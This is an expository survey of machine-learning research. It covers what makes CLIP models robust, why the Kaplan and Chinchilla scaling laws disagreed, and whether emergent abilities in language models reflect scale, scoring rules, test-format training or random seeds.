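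The role of language is less settled than that suggests. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from a search of the same captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust on two web collections, but always less robust on YFCC, so the effect of the training objective depends on the data. Feuer and colleagues also warn against assuming that trends among weak models continue among strong ones. The caption model in the table reached 31.5% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's best CLIP model reached about 76%.

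### What matters about the images

If the training images explain the robustness, it may be because web collections contain close copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

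One study trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet, then retrained it without the 8.3 million LAION images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A classifier trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead.

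The remaining training data still contained many sketches, however. A sketch of a cat may help a model recognize a sketch of a dog without resembling it closely enough to be removed. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and used it to select 57 million photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two. These are the accuracies of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

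| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Much of CLIP's ability to recognize drawings therefore came from training on drawings. Training only on photographs reduced this ability by a similar proportion at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, which is further evidence that dataset size did not cause the reduction.

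But the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the others on unusual photographs, including those in ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. Drawings can't explain that part of CLIP's advantage, and researchers don't yet know which property of web photographs does. Combining more sources may not help. When *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) mixed training sources, the resulting robustness was between the levels each source produced alone. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that neither LAION nor OpenAI's collection made models more robust to every kind of visual change.

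Variety of style has some effect of its own. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on datasets of comparable size with different mixtures of styles. When trained almost only on photographs, it recognized 19.5% of test sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. When the training data also included sketches of the tested objects, it reached 44.3%. Variety alone therefore produced less than half the gain seen when those sketches were included. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust with more styles, but CLIP stayed ahead of them, which is another reason to think its training method makes some difference.

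### Encoders with and without captions

Vision encoders are also part of models that answer questions about pictures. A small network called a connector converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers have usually chosen encoders trained with captions, like CLIP's, because they outperformed encoders trained on pictures alone, such as DINO. But CLIP processed about 12.8 billion images in training, counting repeats, and DINO only 384 million, so the amount of training could also explain the difference in performance.

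*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this confounder on a small scale by training CLIP and DINO encoders of the same design on the same 10 million images. The two were about equally accurate on ImageNet and equally robust on ImageNetV2, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding. CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%). Inside a question-answering model, the two encoders performed similarly on most tasks, but CLIP led by 7.5 points on reading text in pictures. Captions seem to have taught CLIP distinctions that people name and words that are copied from the image into the caption.

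A much larger comparison by researchers at Meta and two universities showed that the value of captions depends on encoder size. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of encoder on the same 2 billion web images, at five sizes. They connected each encoder to the same 8-billion-parameter language model and averaged the scores on 16 question-answering tests:

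| Encoder parameters | Pictures only | Pictures and captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

Increasing the encoder from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters added 4.9 points without captions but only 0.7 with them. The estimated effect of captions therefore depends on which encoders are tested, ranging from a gain of about 3 points with the smallest to a slight loss with the largest.

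Differences of less than a point are weak evidence here. On MathVista, one of the 16 tests, the caption-trained encoder scored 20.1 with 2 billion parameters, 11.8 with 3 billion and 17.9 with 5 billion. The 8.3-point drop alone lowers the average by about half a point. The steady rise without captions is more persuasive than the narrow lead at 7 billion. Fan and colleagues also used each method's standard settings at every size, so better tuning might have helped the large caption-trained encoders. They matched the number of images but not the training compute, and the two methods use different amounts of compute per image.

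Caption-trained encoders were still strongest at reading text and charts. At 2 billion parameters they scored 36.1 on these tasks, against 26.8 for encoders trained only on images. Fan and colleagues suspected that the image-only encoders needed more images containing text. They selected the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents and trained on those repeatedly, keeping the total number of images processed at 2 billion. The image-only score rose to 40.4, higher than the caption-trained encoder's.

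An encoder can evidently learn to represent writing well without captions. On these tasks, better-chosen images can make up for the missing captions. But the researchers did not train the caption-based encoder on the selected images, which might have improved it too, so the result does not show how much captions would add to the same images.

### Resolution, encoder size and connector

Apple tested a wider range of choices for its question-answering models. McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *MM1*, started from a small base model, changed one component at a time and measured performance on eight captioning and question-answering tasks. They tested the models with no worked examples in the prompt, with four and with eight. These are the results for caption-trained encoders with the same training data:

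| Encoder | Image width in pixels | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 224 | 36.9 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| Larger | 224 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Smaller | 336 | 39.9 | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| Larger | 336 | 40.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

The larger encoder, with about twice as many parameters, raised the scores by 0.2 to 1.4 points, while the higher resolution raised them by 2.6 to 3.8. Either change roughly doubles the encoder's computation, since an image 1.5 times as wide and as high contains 2.25 times as many patches to process. At least at these sizes, higher resolution is therefore the better choice for developers who can make only one of these changes.

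Apple's results also fit Meta's finding about size. Encoders trained to reconstruct images, without captions, gained 2.3 to 4.3 points when McKinzie and colleagues increased their size from 600 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers could not say whether this training method was better or worse than CLIP's, because these encoders had been trained on less than half as much data.

McKinzie and colleagues compared three connector designs, from simple averaging to a small convolutional network, and found that the choice made little difference, with none consistently best. The number of tokens the connector passed to the language model mattered more. With too few, the language model may not receive details that the encoder captured.

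The best training data for the combined model depended on the test. Raising the share of captioned images increased the score from 25.8 to 39.3 when the prompt contained no examples. With eight examples in the prompt, the model scored over 61 when at least half of the data came from web documents that mix text and pictures, but 45 without them. A prompt with several worked examples resembles these documents, which probably explains the difference. Apple chose equal shares of captioned images and mixed documents, plus a smaller share of plain text.

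For the encoder tests, McKinzie and colleagues used a language model with 2.9 billion parameters instead of their usual 1.2 billion, to give it enough capacity to benefit from a larger encoder. Apple's largest standard model had 30 billion. An encoder that adds less than a point to the small system might add more to a larger one that can make better use of visual detail, and an ablation at one size of language model can't measure that difference.

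## Model size or training data: the scaling sweep that was corrected

Between 2020 and 2022, developers of language models used most of their additional compute to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Developers favored size partly because the scaling sweep by Kaplan and colleagues seemed to show that it mattered more than data. A second sweep contradicted that result in 2022, and other researchers worked out the reason for the disagreement in 2024.

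### Two answers to one question

Because C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the lowest pretraining loss for that budget. Both sweeps described it with a power law, N ∝ C^a, so the number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). Kaplan and colleagues found that a was 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer following their law would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens.

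Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. Third, they fitted a single equation to all the final losses:

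L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Minimizing L for a fixed C gives a = β/(α + β), so if α and β are equal, size and data should grow at the same rate.

The three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. At 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large. The gap between the two laws widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 leads to a model about five times as large as an exponent of 0.50 does.

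### The Gopher budget

DeepMind tested the new law on the compute budget of Gopher, its largest language model at the time. The law put the best size for that budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion at most. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model at the upper end of the range and called it Chinchilla. The compute figures here come from the 6ND formula:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
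|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, 5 examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

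Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also needed much less compute to run, since it had a quarter of the parameters.

The loss equation shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later published corrected constants for the equation: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.050 from limited size plus 0.132 from limited data, while Chinchilla's is 0.082 plus 0.075. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss, but its additional data lowered it by more, so its total reducible loss was 14% lower than Gopher's.

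Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and data. By the simple formula, Chinchilla had 17% more compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the budgets as equal. This matters little, because under the same loss equation 17% more compute, divided well between size and data, lowers the reducible loss by less than 3%. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, a copy of its parameters stored at higher precision, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same data. In a test with 680-million-parameter models, the new optimizer and the higher-precision copy clearly lowered the loss. Some of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU may therefore come from these other changes rather than from the split between size and data.

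In a smaller but better-controlled experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan and colleagues' law gives, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Both used the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

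### Why the sweeps disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the wrong exponent partly to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warm-up, then lower it gradually (decay). For nearly all their runs, Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule planned for about 131 billion tokens. When they measured a model's loss after 5 billion tokens, the learning rate had hardly begun to decay, so the loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule planned for 5 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look less effective than it was.

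Evidence that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss doesn't show that it changes the best model size. If missing decay harms large and small models equally, the best size stays the same. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by planning a separate decay for every combination of model and compute budget. The exponent relating the best model size to compute barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.57, and the paper later obtained 0.50 with no decay, so the schedule doesn't explain the disagreement over the best size. Decay did lower the loss, and by more as compute grew, so developers still have good reason to match it to the length of the run.

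Another explanation concerns how the researchers counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both model size and compute because the trends looked cleaner without it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to the sizes of DeepMind's models:

total parameters = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

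Here n is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The omitted share is about 83% when n is 1 million, half when n is about 10 million, and under 5% when n is 1 billion.

Leaving out embedding parameters distorts the exponent because they make up a smaller share of larger models. Suppose that compute rises a hundredfold and the best model grows tenfold, from 5.75 million parameters to 57.5 million, as an exponent of 0.50 predicts. Without embeddings, the model's recorded size grows about 41-fold, from 1 million parameters to 41 million, and recorded compute grows about 410-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.62. The full effect is larger because the uncounted parameters appear to use no compute, which also shifts the apparent best size. Pearce and Song simulated training runs from DeepMind's loss equation, over the earlier sweep's range of model sizes and without embeddings, and got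 exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Both figures came from the same runs and differed only in how the parameters were counted, which makes this a cleaner test than most attributions have.

Porian and colleagues looked for further causes by repeating the older sweep and correcting it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit:

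| Setup | Exponent a | R² | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

The last row keeps the corrections for the last layer and the warm-up. The last layer turns the model's final numbers into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Many models reuse the embedding table for this, which is probably why Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer's computation along with the embeddings. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no computation, but the last layer multiplies by the whole table at every token. Leaving it out is therefore largely the same counting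 error that Pearce and Song found.

The warm-up error affected small models most. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. Many small models would have reached their best use of compute before that point, but they needed extra tokens to get through the warm-up. This made the best model at low compute seem smaller than it was, and its training data larger. Larger models didn't have this problem, so the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

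The optimizer settings caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens in every step, a small model at its best size trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and applied a mathematical correction for batch size, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. To imitate that correction, Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimizer but put back the errors in the last layer and the warm-up. This gave an exponent of 0.717, close to the published one. Those two errors therefore account for most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50, because the published figure already allows for the batch size.

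The size of each effect hardly depends on the order of the corrections. Tuning the optimizer lowered the exponent by 0.118 when the other two errors were present and by 0.105 after those errors had been corrected.

The experiments therefore support three causes: the uncounted last layer, the long warm-up and the untuned optimizer. They also count against learning-rate decay as a cause. In Pearce and Song's small models, matching decay to several training lengths even raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues were still partly right if "learning-rate schedule" includes the warm-up. The choice of training text seems to have mattered little. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on a second dataset, and Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on other web text and 0.53 on computer code.

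Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to counting alone, but in Porian and colleagues' first sequence of corrections, counting accounts for 0.13 of a total of 0.34. Porian and colleagues' estimate is more convincing because their runs used about as much compute as the original sweep, roughly a thousand times what Pearce and Song used. However, they tuned their optimizer on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, and this could have favoured the answer they found. They checked their tuning data for this effect and judged it to be small.

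All five lines in the table fit their points almost perfectly, including the one with the wrong exponent. A high R² rules out large random errors, but an error that changes steadily with model size shifts every point in the same direction and leaves the line smooth. Adding more runs with the same warm-up would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues could have found the problem only by varying something they had held constant, or by training larger models, for which all three errors shrink.

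### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The second sweep contained errors too. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, the loss equation, implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model trained with Chinchilla's compute, while the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading each loss from the colour of its point, then refitted the equation.

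They found two mistakes. The paper gave the data exponent β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The larger mistake was in the fitting program, which searches for the constants that minimize the errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of the lead researchers confirmed this.

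The early stop also made the result look far too certain. The published range for the exponent a was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and the ratio of data to model size at about 20 tokens per parameter. The correction removed the conflict between the three methods and strengthened the original conclusion.

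These mistakes were easier to fix than those in the first sweep because the training runs were sound, so anyone with the losses could refit the curve. Recounting the first sweep's parameters also requires no new training, but correcting its long warm-up means training the models again.

### How fitting choices change the law

The second method, which fits parabolas, has become the most popular of the three, and Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can give a wrong answer even on noise-free synthetic data. A parabola is symmetric, but the real loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's minimum is slightly off the best model size. The error is about 4% with the published Chinchilla exponents and models from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times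 it. This percentage is the same at every compute budget, so the fitted exponent is still correct and nothing in the final plot looks wrong.

Errors in real sweeps can be larger. Czech and colleagues recovered the sweep data behind Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and found that fitting parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than fitting the loss equation directly. They estimated that this wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. The waste was small relative to the error because loss changes slowly near the best model size. Most of the error disappeared when they excluded budgets whose runs were poorly centred on the minimum or showed too little curvature.

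The choice of runs also affects the direct fit. If a researcher trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, so the fit can't reliably separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs with a single ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. The average R² fell to 0.78 for the Chinchilla equation and 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues' equation. In 183 of 900 fits of the Kaplan equation, the fitting program left two of the four constants practically at their starting values, much like the early stop that Besiroglu and colleagues found.

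Even a good fit over the whole range of runs is weak evidence that an equation will predict accurately beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two equations into one. On one large set of runs, the combined equation had an R² of 0.998 and the Chinchilla equation 0.995. For models larger than those used in the fit, the Chinchilla equation's error in predicting loss was about three times that of the combined equation.

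Readers often can't check such choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 28 described their curve-fitting method, 19 came with analysis code and 17 provided the scores or the trained models. Fifteen did not explain their method of counting parameters or compute, the choice that had distorted the first sweep's results. Only 13 included models above 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate.

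## Sudden jumps on benchmarks: scale, scoring rule or training data

Scaling laws predict loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Scores on particular tests can instead stay near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. In 2022, researchers mostly at Google collected dozens of these jumps and linked them to scale. Later experiments traced part of the suddenness to the tests' scoring rules, training on the test format, and random variation between training runs.

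### Abilities that appeared with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend among the smaller ones. Most of their examples use prompts that contain a few solved cases of the task. Models score about as well as random guessing up to some scale, then well above it:

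| Task | Near chance | Clearly above chance | Training compute of the models above chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | Smaller versions of GPT-3 | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Models with up to about 10 billion parameters | Models with 70 to 280 billion | 3 to 5 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | GPT-3 with 175 billion, Chinchilla with 70 billion | PaLM with 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

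Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, since each question has four options, whereas Gopher and Chinchilla both reached at least 60%.

Later results also corrected an earlier explanation for failure on the Word in Context test. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might have caused it to fail, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the ordinary one-directional design, but its 540-billion-parameter version did much better than its 62-billion-parameter version, so scale was enough to improve performance.

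Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a particular model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although both took more compute to train. Better training data or a different architecture could explain this, but nobody had run the ablations to check because they would have cost too much. The sizes in the table therefore apply to particular model families.

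Many readers nevertheless remembered the thresholds. The review *Emergence* (2025) likens the appearance of these abilities to a phase transition in physics, and counts more than 5,500 citations of Wei and colleagues' work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as appearing suddenly when model size or compute crosses a threshold, though it also covers the dispute about them. If scale alone can produce an ability without warning, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one that no test of earlier models would have revealed.

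### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

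| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Halving the number of mistakes from four to two adds only 10 points to the exact-match score, while halving it again to one adds 24. A model family that improves steadily can therefore seem to make no progress for a long time and then learn the task all at once. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero more than half the time, the same as a model that could not do the task at all.

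Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in real answers are not independent, so they checked the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On the longer answers, exact match showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct each one, the improvement was gradual. When they kept exact match but added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

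Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Raising that probability from 10% to 30% doesn't improve the score if another option still ranks higher. The Brier score avoids this threshold by adding up the squared errors in the probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They also created jumps in image models that had shown none before, by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

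More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those rules. Rescoring the same answers under a different rule is better evidence of whether the rule causes the jumps, because nothing else changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger scale and its suddenness to the scoring rule. They do not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. Separating the two causes matters more to a forecaster than to some users. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so a programmer may care most about the jump in exact match.

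### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rule could explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They thought this was only a partial explanation because it could not predict when the score would rise.

Some jumps remain after the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models with the same mixture of text, tokenizer and architecture. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical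 word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

Models of different sizes with the same loss had almost the same scores. A small model trained for longer could therefore score as well as a larger one, so loss predicts scores better than size does. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens. Their scores followed the same curves but remained near chance on the four difficult benchmarks. The evidence for what happens below a loss of 2.2 thus comes from only three training runs.

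The Brier score fell before the threshold because the early models became less confident in their mistakes, without getting better at finding the answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a model that confidently picks wrong answers has a higher, worse score. The early models were only approaching 0.75 from above. The average probability of the correct option, another smooth measure, stayed flat until the threshold. An improvement in a smooth score can therefore look like the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described even when models have not become better at the task.

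In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, remained when they measured probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, although these are general statistics rather than measures of success at a task.

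The 2.2 threshold is not universal, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text used to measure it. Training data can also shift the threshold, even when loss is measured the same way. Snell and colleagues compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differed only in their training text, and measured the loss of both on the same web pages. V2 rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than V1. So loss replaces size as the best single predictor only when the training data is fixed.

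### Practice with the test format

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines one way training data can shift where a jump appears. Since late 2023, several developers have added instructions and question-and-answer material to their pretraining text, or chosen the text by its effect on benchmark scores. This gives the model practice in the kind of task the benchmark sets, and it isn't cheating, because the test questions themselves need not be in the data.

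The researchers took 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from random guessing. c marks the compute at which scores start to rise, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

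Next, they trained every model on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained a lot from this training and newer ones gained little, as expected if the newer ones had already had similar training.

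To check the method, the researchers deliberately gave copies of the older models an advantage by training them on the same kind of task data. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups received the full preparation, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. So the adjustment can remove an advantage that came from practice, but it might also remove other advantages. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so it could hide a real difference in what the models had learned before.

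Changing the format of the questions avoids that problem, because it requires no further training. In a cloze test, the model never sees a list of options. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. These are the differences between newer and older models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal preparation |
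|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models clearly outperformed the older ones only when choosing answers from a list. That is strong evidence that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable. It also counts against memorized test questions as the main cause, since a model that had memorized the answers should have done better with or without a list.

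Training on practice questions also made the sudden jump appear at lower compute. Without this training, the older models began to rise above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After 6,400 practice questions they did so at 5.6 × 10^21, and after 64,000 at 5.6 × 10^20, about a twenty-third of the original compute. With practice, a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also fitted much better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. The scoring rule stayed the same, and switching to the Brier score without the practice did not remove the jump.

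The same models can therefore support quite different conclusions about scale. Every model in the open Pythia family scored at chance on MMLU before the preparation, so scaling them up looked pointless. After the preparation, their scores rose with compute along much the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a language model during training and found that its competence with facts also depended on the question format. The model became competent at completing sentences about the facts after 70,000 training steps, at answering open questions after 85,000, and at multiple choice after 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000 steps. When a model appears to have learned a fact therefore depends on which format is tested.

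### Luck in individual training runs

Most scaling sweeps train one model at each size. Each model's initial parameters and the order of its training data depend on a random seed, the number used to start a random number generator. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to see how much the seed matters.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely failed, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successes became the majority.

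Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of small models and 70% of larger ones learn a task. A researcher who trains one of each has a 49% chance of seeing only the larger one succeed, which would make the ability seem to require the larger size. There is a 42% chance that both succeed or both fail, and a 9% chance that only the small one succeeds. Whichever result the researcher sees, the larger size raises the chance of learning the task from 30% to 70%.

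Models still needed a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, and single-layer models failed however wide they were. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a sweep with one run per size would probably overestimate it.

Training large language models 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most of the smaller models scored near 0% on MMLU because they could not produce an answer in the required form. With 10%, some still scored near 0%, while the rest scored at least 25%. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around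 chance or higher.

Much of this jump consists of learning to name one of the four options, which fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding about format. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule had not created them. When they measured loss on general text, there was only one group.

With 10% practice questions, every 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to model size, but they trained those models for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two, so longer training could explain some of the difference. Both experiments used small models, and the Qwen runs shared most of their starting parameters. Researchers don't know how often large models split into two groups, because developers seldom train the same model twice.

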